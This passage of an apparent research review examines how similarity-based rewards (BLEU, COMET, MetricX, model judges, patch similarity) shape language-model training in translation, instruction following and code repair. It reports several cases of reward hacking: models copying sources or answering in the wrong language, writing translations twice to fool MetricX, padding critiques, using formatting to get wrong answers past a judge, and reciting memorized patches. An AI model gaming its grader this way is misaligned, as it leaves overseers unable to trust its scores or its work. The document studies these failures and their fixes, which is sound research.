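| Ukrainian | 0.832 | Russian 0.807, Chinese 0.540 | 0.472 | 0.329 |
| Chinese | 0.862 | Russian 0.655, Ukrainian 0.644 | 0.435 | 0.391 |

When Ukrainian was requested, Russian output lowered the score by only 0.025. Even Chinese output scored higher than an unrelated sentence in the requested language. Zouhar and colleagues left CometKiwi out of this test because it uses no reference, so nothing in its input indicates which language was requested.

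*ACES* (2022), a set of 36,476 test examples from the universities of Zurich and Edinburgh, covers untranslated text and output in the wrong language. *ACES* (2023) reports how consistently metrics scored the better translation higher on these examples, on a scale from −1 (never) to 1 (always).

| Metric | Uses a reference | Untranslated text | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | 0.353 | 0.660 |
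| chrF | Yes | 0.781 | 0.693 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.718 | 0.078 |
| CometKiwi | No | −0.105 | −0.307 |

CometKiwi scored the bad translation higher more than half the time, both for untranslated text and for output in the wrong language. COMET-22 handled untranslated text well but did little better than chance on wrong-language output. BLEU and chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, did best on wrong-language output. But on the benchmark's combined score, which covers all types of error, CometKiwi got 17.95 and BLEU got −2.86. The 2022 paper advised metric developers to rely less on surface overlap with the reference and to build in information about the language, which is sensible as long as they do both.

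### Training on quality estimation

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, had translation models write eight versions of each sentence and fine-tuned them on whichever version a quality-estimation metric scored highest. For a Chinese line about how to drink whisky, COMET-QE gave a correct English translation 2.84, a German one 4.58, and an English one padded with invented advice 5.60.

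In one run on English, Ukrainian and Czech, the model drifted into the wrong languages. Its score on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares the output with a reference, fell from 59.4 to 41.4, but its score on COMET with a reference rose from 71.2 to 73.6. A metric that uses a reference therefore does not always penalize wrong-language output. He, Wang and colleagues counted copied sources as wrong-language errors, so their error rates don't show how common copying was.

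Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found a more extreme case. They wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations, so they trained on source sentences alone. The reward came from MetricX, a Google metric that scores translations from −25 to 0, with or without a reference. They used GRPO with eight outputs per sentence to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open multilingual model, and compared three versions of the reward. The last column gives spBLEU scores, a form of BLEU that works on word pieces, for translation out of seven major test languages.

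| Reward | Wrong-language output | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.67% | 83.02 | 15.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.00 | 1.47 |
| MetricX + language check | 3.96% | 79.09 | 12.38 |
| MetricX + language check + word alignment | 4.44% | 65.24 | 18.11 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.04 | |

Liu and colleagues report that models trained on such rewards can end up repeating the source sentence, and that the metric scores the repetition as perfect. The 92.43% figure also includes translations into a third language and paraphrases in the source language, so it does not measure copying alone. In one English-to-Chinese example, MetricX gave −3.08 to an English paraphrase and −2.36 to a Korean translation, both near the top of its scale.

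A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, exploited MetricX in another way, by writing its translation twice. MetricX receives its texts joined together, so with no real reference available, it treated the second copy as a human reference and gave the first a high score for matching it. The model did this in 100% of cases in a preliminary experiment, although larger models did not.

In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that BLEU fell quickly while the reward stayed high when they trained with GRPO on COMET or CometKiwi alone. They attributed the drop to vague paraphrases and source words copied into the output. This is limited evidence of copying, because they gave no rate for either fault and a good free translation can also lower BLEU. They also wrote, in the caption to their training curves, that translation quality improved under every reward they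 tried.

Reference-free training can also improve translations without causing widespread copying. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) rewarded NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, with the average of its CometKiwi and LaBSE scores. The LaBSE score is the cosine similarity between the source and output vectors, so an exact copy gets the maximum of 1. Yet the model's chrF++ score, which measures overlap with human references, rose for all 13 target languages, by as much as 5.03 points. Widespread copying of the English source would have lowered it sharply.

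The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because the run in which He, Wang and colleagues saw severe wrong-language errors also used NLLB-200. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues changed only a small set of added weights, which they thought kept the model from drifting. Another possible reason is that their model rarely produced a copy for training to reinforce. Their one collapse came in a longer run, where Tibetan fell below 2 points on chrF++. They traced it to GRPO magnifying tiny differences in reward between outputs into large updates, and recommended keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last.

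### English output caused by a readability reward

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to translate English into easily readable Chinese. They used BLEURT to reward accuracy and TRank, which rates how easy a text is to read, to reward readability. The share of outputs not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after ordinary GRPO. The cause was not exploitation of a similarity score, although answering in English may look like it.

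The readability reward was responsible. Its score improved during training while BLEURT fell from 0.69 to 0.62, so the similarity grader was penalizing the change. The same thing happened in Japanese, where the model learned to avoid difficult words and eventually Japanese altogether. One English output scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, while a real Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69. The English output simplified the source rather than copying it exactly. This is reward hacking but not a reference-copying exploit.

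GRPO allowed this because it adds the rewards before standardizing them, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 1/√26 and 5/√26, or about 0.20 and 0.98. Ichihara and colleagues standardized each reward before adding them, which gives each a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. This reduced non-Chinese output to 5.6%.

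A heavy readability penalty for any output that wasn't in Chinese reduced non-Chinese output even more, to 1.2% under ordinary GRPO. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the model trained with this penalty beat the untrained model 71.5% of the time, close to the 71.7% for separate standardization without a penalty. Using both gave 0.6% non-Chinese output and a 74.0% win rate.

Standardizing the rewards only stops one from outweighing another. It worked here because BLEURT gave the bad outputs low scores. If every reward were high for copied text, as CometKiwi and LaBSE might be, giving them equal influence would not help.

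### What the other repairs miss

The simplest fix is to run a language identifier on each output and reject anything in the wrong language, which catches outputs that copy the whole source sentence. He, Wang and colleagues combined this check with limits on length, and BLEURT in their worst run then rose to 65.9 instead of falling to 41.4. They warned that language identification is unreliable for languages with very little data, which are often the ones that depend on training without references. Language identification also can't detect made-up content in the right language.

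Liu and colleagues found that a language check alone was not enough. It removed most of the wrong-language output, but the translations were too long and spBLEU was still lower than before training. They therefore added a measure of *word alignment*, which pairs each word in the source with a word of similar meaning in the output. If the pairs cover few of the output's words, the model has probably added material, and if they cover few of the source's words, it has probably left something out. The full reward was:

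reward = −25 if the language is wrong; otherwise MetricX + 20 × alignment F1

Word alignment corrected the length but increased the incentive to copy, because the closest match for any source word is the word itself. Liu and colleagues noticed that translations could end up with source words mixed in, which their language identifier often missed. They added a second tool to find the foreign passages and removed them before calculating the alignment.

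For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the final model's translations to the original model's in 42% of cases, and 34% were ties. For English to Kannada, they preferred the final model's in 51% of cases, and 39% were ties. The weight on alignment still needed tuning, since raising it from 20 to 25 lowered spBLEU on the development data from 19.71 to 16.66.

Language checks also have to allow for text that should be copied unchanged, such as names. Penalties for similarity to the source, like those developed for paraphrasing, would have to do the same.

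Where human translations exist, adding BLEU to the reward can fix the problem. Ye and colleagues changed their reward to the sum of BLEU and COMET, and both scores then rose together during training. The model can't exploit BLEU's best-known fault, which is that copying the reference scores highest, because it has no access to the reference. It can copy the source, but this earns almost no BLEU because the source is in another language and shares few word sequences with the reference.

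Adding BLEU also brings back its bias against good translations worded differently from the reference. BLEU detects a few untranslated words less reliably than a whole untranslated sentence, as its 0.353 in *ACES* suggests. Liu and colleagues could not use it because they had no references to train with.

Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a narrower use of overlap in a system that ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs at WMT 2025. Its reward combined a larger successor to COMET with a language model's rating and a penalty for repetition. Tencent was concerned that COMET-style scores might miss specialized terms, so it also rewarded the share of key terms that the output had in common with the reference. Copying a source word does not increase this part of the reward unless the human translator also kept that word.

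## Reference answers as rewards for general language models, 2025–2026

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for most mathematics problems but not for advice, explanations or doctors' notes. Developers usually score such answers with a reward model, which takes a large collection of human preferences to train. In 2025, several research groups went back to rewarding similarity to a reference answer, the method that had produced broken summaries in the 2010s.

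One reason is that strong language models can now write the references cheaply. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to 50,000 instructions from DeepSeek-V3 for $23 and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for $237.

The new rewards differ in what they compare. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes a model that writes medical notes from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o lists reference claims for each conversation in advance, and the reward is the F1 score between those claims and the claims in the model's note. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) uses the cosine similarity between a model's explanation and a reference explanation, with a separate point for the right final answer. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a language model extracts points of content and style from the reference, and simple rules check the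 model's output for them.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

The best case for similarity rewards comes from Chang and colleagues, who used plain BLEU. They first tested whether BLEU scores match human preferences, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. For 889 prompts, they counted how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was also the one the user preferred.

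| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

With five references, BLEU came within a few points of the reward models. The gap would be even smaller using the 75.6% that the paper's introduction gives for the larger reward model. But guessing would give 50%, and always choosing the longer answer gives 65.1%, so length alone could account for much of BLEU's success.

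In one example, BLEU also scored a correct answer above a wrong one. A user asked for the world's population in 2000, with the answer in both Ukrainian and English. An answer that labeled both languages and gave 6.1 billion scored 0.18, while an answer with a wrong figure scored 0.10.

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), by contrast, reports that overlap scores correlate poorly with human preferences on long answers. The two findings may be compatible, because Chang and colleagues left out answers longer than 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and found that BLEU agreed less with users when the reference and the answers differed greatly in length. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's, which may be why Gemini's did worse. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where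 there are many ways to write the same result.

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 instructions with responses from Tulu 3, a public dataset. Most of the instructions concerned writing. People had written 45% of the responses, and language models had written the rest. The researchers ran each base model on all the instructions and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained the model on those 5,000 for one pass of 1,250 steps, using GRPO with BLEU as the reward and eight answers per instruction.

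In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, training on the 1,000 hardest instructions raised the average benchmark score from 34.3 to 45.3. Training on 1,000 random instructions raised it to 40.7, and training on 1,000 easy ones lowered it to 33.4.

The main experiment compared BLEU with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the reference responses word by word. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers on four benchmarks, and the scores below are averages across them.

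| Model | Before training | BLEU reward | Reward model | Fine-tuning, one pass | Fine-tuning, 1,250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 32.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 32.1 |

BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model on two of the three models and fell 2.4 points short on the smallest. The gains did not come from GRPO alone, because random rewards gave only 35.3 on the larger Qwen model and 25.8 on the smaller one. BLEU is therefore a workable reward, but on these benchmarks, fine-tuning on the references for the same number of steps beat it on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama.

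Results also depended on which model wrote the references, but did not follow that model's general ability. In another test on the 1,000 hardest instructions, references from Claude gave an average score of 42.4, and those from a small Llama model gave 41.9. Gemini's gave only 34.6, almost no improvement. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but training capped the model's answers at 512, so the model often could not have matched their length.

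Human ratings were consistent with the benchmarks. Two raters compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which was which. The first rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs. The second did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward-model-trained model's answer in the other 47.5%. Both raters were co-authors of the paper, although they had no part in setting up the test.

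The BLEU-trained model's clearest advantage over the one trained with a reward model was in factual accuracy. VeriScore, an automatic checker, splits an answer into claims and looks for web pages that support them. On three sets of questions, it found support for 63.9%, 84.9% and 49.4% of the BLEU-trained model's claims, compared with 56.0%, 81.6% and 45.0% of the other model's.

VeriScore does not measure whether an answer is right. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained, reward-model-trained and fine-tuned models all named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and each gave a different wrong birth date. VeriScore still accepted the BLEU-trained model's claim that she was the oldest living person.

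### What a hidden reference leaves to copy

The model in these experiments saw only the instruction. A request for four headlines about a discovery in bio-energy shares few phrases with a good set of headlines, so copying the request would earn little reward. The remaining way to score well was to do what good answers usually do, which here meant giving the right facts in the requested format and at a suitable length. BLEU's n-gram precision discourages padding, and its brevity penalty discourages very short answers. Chang and colleagues found that neither part alone agreed well with human judgments.

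Chang and colleagues' models did develop a verbal habit, but apparently not from the references. The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27.1% of answers (7B) and 51.6% (3B) with "Certainly!", a word that appears in fewer than 1% of the references. The models trained with the reward model favored "Sure!" instead. The researchers think GRPO amplified a tendency Qwen already had.

Several conditions in which copying could score well remain untested. One is a task whose source text resembles the reference, such as a light edit. A base model can score well on such a task by repeating the prompt, so the selection of hard instructions may have removed many such tasks. Chang and colleagues did not report how a copied prompt would score.

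The main runs used each instruction only once, so the effect of longer training is also untested. An exploit that the model rarely produces at first might need more training steps to become common.

Chang and colleagues also did not measure what happens when the model already knows the references. They first fine-tuned the Llama model on all 50,000 instructions and responses because it could not otherwise handle conversational prompts, then rewarded it for matching 5,000 of the same responses. Its modest gain, from 29.1 to 32.2, gives no sign of harm, but they did not check how often it recited a reference. The model may also have memorized little from a single pass, so a larger model that had seen the responses many times might behave differently.

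### More matches without copying

Hiding the reference makes copying harder, but a model can raise its similarity score in other ways. The critic model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reads two answers to a prompt, writes critiques of them and picks the better one. If only the right pick is rewarded, the model can easily earn the reward by guessing between the two. Even strong models gave flawed critiques for 20 to 30% of their correct picks. The researchers therefore added a reward for raising the same points as human critics.

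To choose a measure of similarity, they labeled 49 model-written critiques as sound or unsound and tested which scores could distinguish the two. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared all the points in each critique with those made by humans, recall was right 93.9% of the time and F1 85.7%. When Gemini judged the critiques without human ones for comparison, it was right only 73.5% of the time. Because the test used a fixed set of critiques, it could not show how a score would behave once a model trained against it. Recall was the most accurate measure in the test but failed as a reward, because the critic learned to write more and more critiques.

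The reward they settled on used F1 on the main points only:

reward = −1 if the format is invalid; 0 if the pick is wrong; 1 + λ × *m* if the pick is right

Here *m* is 1 if the F1 score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of the human critiques. This is a *gated reward*, meaning the critic must meet one criterion before it can earn credit for another. A critique that resembles the human one earns nothing if the critic picks the wrong answer.

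Because most of the training data had no human critiques, a second network learned to predict this reward for the rest. The method raised the 7-billion-parameter critic's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven individual scores average 63.4%.)

In longer training, the critic began repeating itself. Its responses grew very long and its similarity reward rose, but it picked the better answer less often. Repetition could raise the reward if the grader counted every repeated point as a match. For example, if the human critic made four points and the model makes two of them plus two irrelevant ones, precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5, just short of the threshold. If the model then repeats one of its good points six more times and each repetition counts, precision rises to 0.8 and F1 to 0.62. In response,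 the researchers instructed the grading model to check first for repeated arguments.

An emotion-recognition model in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) exploited a similar weakness in its reward, which compared the emotions the model listed for a person with the correct labels. Synonyms did not affect the score, but each additional word gave another chance to match a label, so the lists grew longer. *AffectGPT-RL* added penalties for length, including one that is the number of correct labels divided by the number of words listed.

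These are cases of reward hacking but not reference-copying exploits. Neither model could see the exemplar, and the critic copied only itself.

### Judges that compare meaning

A language model acting as judge can recognize a correct answer worded differently from the reference, especially if the judge is given the reference. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, half of them correct according to human labelers. On free-text answers, GPT-4o's verdicts were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Math-Verify, a rule-based checker designed for mathematics. Without the reference, the overall accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best judge in the test, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

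Judges did worse when a match depended on meaning. GPT-4o correctly judged 93.3% of free-text answers that had to match a specific string, but only 85.3% of those that had to match in meaning. Yan and colleagues also collected 1,000 difficult cases on which strong judges had disagreed. GPT-4o got 72.6% of these right, barely better than the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting every answer. Larger models tended to err by accepting wrong answers, which would reward mistakes if their judgments were used in training.

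According to OpenAI's guide to graders, customers could reward a model using BLEU, METEOR, several versions of ROUGE or approximate string matching. They could use cosine similarity between embeddings only for evaluation. The guide recommends text similarity for open-ended answers, for example when experts have written reference answers in paragraph form. It doesn't describe how OpenAI trains its own models.

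Customers could also write instructions for a model judge. A judge that followed OpenAI's sample instruction literally would give full marks only for an exact match. It would give a perfect paraphrase half marks, the same as a loosely related answer.

A developer can instead score only whether two answers mean the same thing. In the cooking example, the honest paraphrase and the copied question would then both get full marks, so GRPO would favor neither.

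The guide warns customers about grader hacking and advises them to make loopholes hard to find. It recommends comparing the judge with human experts, showing it examples of great, fair and poor answers, and adding difficult cases over time. This advice is sensible, but it does not mention testing how a copy of the prompt or the reference scores.

OpenAI is withdrawing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company announced the shutdown of the evaluation platform, including its graders, on June 3, 2026, and scheduled it for November 30. Fine-tuning follows a separate timetable. *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum, quotes a notice that existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027.

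### Wrong answers that judges accept

A judge with the right answer in its prompt can still accept a wrong one. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case. In a set of 16 training runs, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct.

After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The other 15 runs showed nothing similar.

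The model had not learned the answers. On a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's responses correct, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer, down from 8.0% before training. Among the responses marked correct, 85% lacked the answer. The post does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak on the training curve.

The change was in the formatting. On HotpotQA, 59% of the model's responses had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section. Five repeated gradings gave nearly the same result, so random error in the judge did not explain the high marks.

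Su tested whether formatting was responsible by having GPT-4o add headers and bullet points to several models' responses without changing their answers. Scores for the models that had not found the exploit rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. The exploiting model gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4 on HotpotQA. These results support the formatting explanation, although Su did not report checking whether GPT-4o had improved any answers.

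Su then replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt for judging whether the two answers mean the same thing. The exploit has not reappeared since, over many runs. It had occurred in only one of 16 runs with the original prompt, so its absence may be partly due to chance.

A reward model trained to use reference answers can also fail. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained one to estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, given the reference answer. It was right 89.4% of the time on the mathematics part of VerifyBench, more often than any other verifier they compared. When they used it, without updating it, as the reward for training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the training reward rose to nearly 1 while average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 54.9% to 38.9%.

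Both failures came from the judge, which accepted wrong answers, so the model could earn reward without matching the exemplar. The exemplar was hidden from the model in both cases, and neither failure involved copying it.

Hong and colleagues prevented the collapse by continuing to train the reward model alongside the model it was grading. For each problem, they took a solution that Math-Verify had accepted and used a language model to alter it so that it reached a wrong answer. The reward model then learned to score the original higher than the altered version. Math-Verify suited this purpose because 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, although it failed to accept 37% of correct solutions.

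Average accuracy rose to 58.0%, slightly above the 57.5% from using Math-Verify alone as the reward. The method requires a rule that can reliably identify some right answers, and most open-ended tasks have no such rule.

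## Code patches scored against the developer's fix, 2025–2026

Developers can check a bug fix by running the program's tests, a kind of grader that advice and essays lack. But running tests is resource-intensive because each fix needs a working copy of its project. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted in *Nemotron-Cascade* that this had limited earlier reinforcement learning on bug fixes to about 10,000 tasks.

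Comparing the model's fix with the one a developer wrote takes less work. Open-source projects publish their fixes as *patches*, which list the lines to remove and the lines to add, often alongside the bug report that prompted them. The grader uses the developer's patch as an exemplar, which is left out of the prompt but may be in the model's training data.

### The SWE-RL reward

SWE-RL, a training method from 2025, uses bug reports paired with the patches that developers accepted. The model reads a report and the complete contents of the relevant files, reasons about the fault, and writes its changes. A script converts the changes into a patch and calculates the reward:

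reward = −1 if the output has the wrong format; otherwise the similarity of the two patches, from 0 to 1

The similarity comes from SequenceMatcher, a text-comparison tool included with the programming language Python. The Python documentation gives its formula:

similarity = 2 × M / T

T is the total number of characters in the two texts, and M is the number that match. The tool finds the longest run of characters that the texts share, then looks for further matches on either side of it. Identical texts score 1. Malformed output scores −1, so a valid patch that has nothing in common with the developer's scores higher than one the script can't read.

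The researchers also tried a stricter reward that gave credit only for an exact match with the developer's patch. The average reward stayed near zero because two programmers seldom fix a bug with the same characters, so GRPO had few differences in reward to learn from. Graded similarity supplies those differences by giving partial credit.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified after being trained this way. The benchmark consists of 500 real bug reports from Python projects and scores patches by running tests, not by comparing them with the developer's fix, so the model must have learned more than how to make its patches look like developers' code.

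*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends using tests as the main reward for fixing reported bugs whenever tests are available. It recommends similarity only as a supporting reward, for example to make training cheaper or more stable.

### A wrong fix that outscores a right one

Suppose a program should never report a total above 100, but a bug lets it do so. The developer adds two lines that set the total to 100 whenever it is higher. The table compares this patch with two others. The comparison covers only the added code and ignores spaces and line breaks.

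| Patch | Added code | Fixes the bug | M | T | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | `if total > 100: total = 100` | Yes | 21 | 42 | 1 |
| One symbol wrong | `if total < 100: total = 100` | No | 20 | 42 | 0.95 |
| Written differently | `total = min(total, 100)` | Yes | 9 | 41 | 0.44 |

The second patch raises every lower total to 100 and leaves higher ones unchanged. It still scores more than twice as high as the third patch, which is correct and arguably neater. If a GRPO group contained equal numbers of these two patches, each wrong one would get an advantage of +1 and each correct one −1. Full patches also include file names and some unchanged lines, which would narrow the score gap without changing the order.

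Comparing patches protects against one kind of copying. A model that returns the source code unchanged produces an empty patch, which shares no edits with the developer's. Comparing whole files would give the unchanged code a high similarity score, because most fixes change only a few lines.

### Comparing what the patches do

Wang and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, built a reward that depends less on wording. It has four cases:

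- 1 if the patch is textually identical to the developer's
- 0 if the code is unchanged
- −1 if the patch is unreadable
- otherwise, a *semantic* similarity score from a language model

For the semantic score, they used the probability that Kimi-Dev-72B, an open coding model, assigned to "yes" when asked whether the two patches were similar in meaning. For comparison, they also trained with a *lexical* score, which compares the text of the patches as SWE-RL does. They tried each reward with and without a cutoff that turned scores below 0.5 into 0.

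All the runs started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of SWE-bench tasks solved, averaged over four attempts. The researchers supplied the files that needed changing in one test and the four files that a search had ranked highest in the other.

| Reward | Cutoff at 0.5 | Right files supplied | Top four files supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | | 41.7% | 38.8% |
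| Lexical | No | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Lexical | Yes | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Semantic | No | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Semantic | Yes | 42.9% | 42.1% |

With the cutoff, the lexical reward did slightly better on both tests. The share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts also rose, from 57.0% to 58.0% on one test and from 54.0% to 55.2% on the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that lexical scores below 0.5 are unreliable guidance. The cutoff did not help the semantic reward in the same way, so they thought low semantic scores were still informative.

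The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A gain of 0.2 points on 500 tasks is one extra task, and the comparison uses only one training run per reward. A cutoff also can't distinguish a bad patch from a good one written differently from the developer's fix. In the example above, it would reduce the correct fix's score from 0.44 to 0 and leave the wrong one's at 0.95.

The results show that similarity rewards can be useful for code. In the final training, which used the semantic reward without a cutoff, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 39.6% to 43.1% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE, a model more than twice as large whose developers rewarded it for passing tests, scored 42.2%. The two models differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison of the rewards, but the similarity grader, which needs fewer resources, was clearly good enough to train a competitive model.

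Security bugs are a harder case, because large collections of them often lack the software needed to run the programs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, argued that lexical rewards penalize valid fixes that a developer would have written differently. Their reward averaged BLEU with three measures of program structure:

- grammatical structure
- the order in which the program can execute its statements
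- the movement of values between variables

Switching from a BLEU-only reward to this one raised the model's CodeBLEU score by a relative 7.67%. But CodeBLEU combines BLEU with grammar and data-flow comparisons, so the new reward directly trained the model on much of what the test measured. The model also received more training after the switch. Yang and colleagues also had four experts rate 309 patches, and 58% earned at least 3 out of 5, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. The experts rated similarity to the developer's fix, so their ratings don't establish how many of the patches removed the vulnerability.

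### How a hidden patch becomes copyable

Hiding the developer's patch from the prompt prevents copying only if the model hasn't memorized it. Language models learn from public code, which includes many of the projects that supply these training tasks. If a model has seen a fix often enough, the bug report can lead it to reproduce the fix from memory, and a similarity reward would then reinforce doing so.

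A fix recited from memory is the developer's own, so it often works and would also pass a grader that runs tests. Copying is fine for someone who just wants that bug fixed. It is a reference-copying exploit when the purpose is to teach or measure debugging, because a new bug has no published fix for the model to recall.

Repair models can reproduce a developer's fix exactly much more often when their training data includes code from the same project. Yang and colleagues compared a random division of security fixes into training and test data, which could put functions from one project in both parts, with a division that kept each project entirely in one part. Under the second division, the exact-match scores of several earlier repair models were 88% to 90% lower, and their CodeBLEU scores were 21% to 30% lower. Their developers had trained these models to imitate fixes word by word, without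 a similarity reward.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The clearest examples of recitation come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

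OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's number, description, developer patch and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much specific information each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not told the model too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

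All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks, but the published examples differ in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** needed only a task's number. It reproduced the complete Django patch, which changed how two patterns check usernames, down to the line numbers.
- **GPT-5.2** received a task number and part of the bug report's title. It produced the two lines that the developer had added to Django's login code.
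- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a task number and a short description of a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library. It quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word.

The Claude example is weaker evidence of a remembered fix than it looks. The developer's patch deleted the quoted lines, so they came from the original program, which a model working on the task could read. Quoting them showed that Claude remembered the old file, but GPT-5's question had already revealed that the fix removed this behavior.

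The GPT-5.2 example shows how a recited patch can go wrong. OpenAI described the model's answer as the exact patch, but GPT-5.2 put the two added lines in the wrong place. The lines stop the login if the username is missing. The developer put them after a step that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address, but GPT-5.2 put them before it. Its version would therefore reject people who log in that way, yet a patch-similarity reward would still score it highly because the added lines are identical to the developer's.

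OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could reproduce. Fifteen turns of questioning may also draw out details that a model wouldn't recall while fixing a bug, although the `edit_only` case shows that recall can happen during ordinary work.

In a separate part of the audit, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. The figure applies only to this difficult group, which makes up 27.6% of the benchmark.

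In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the developer's solution that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests for the code checker Pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentioned, so any fix that used a different name failed. Like a similarity grader, these tests reject good work that differs from the exemplar, and they favor a model that remembers the original patch. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

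OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning method found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model produced a complete patch word for word.

### How closely agents' patches match developers' patches

Two 2026 studies measured similarity in patches that coding agents wrote during ordinary repair work. Both used SEC-bench, a set of 300 security bugs in C and C++ programs, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

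Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, designed a score called DiffBLEU to find memorized patches:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU + 0.3 × weighted BLEU + 0.2 × syntax match + 0.2 × data-flow match

Weighted BLEU gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords. The first two terms compare the patches after removing comments and replacing numbers and text strings with placeholders. They also distinguish added lines from removed ones, so deleting a line doesn't match adding it. The last two terms compare the structure of the code around the changes.

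The researchers classified a patch as memorized if its DiffBLEU score was above 0.75. To set this cutoff, they had three security researchers judge whether 100 model-written patches were substantially similar to the developers' patches. They then tested the cutoff on another 100 patches. The reviewers considered every patch it flagged similar, and only 1.1% of the patches it did not flag.

The table gives the share of patches that scored above the cutoff on SEC-bench. The models working alone saw only the faulty code and its immediate context, while the agents could explore the whole project and run the program.

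| Model | Alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

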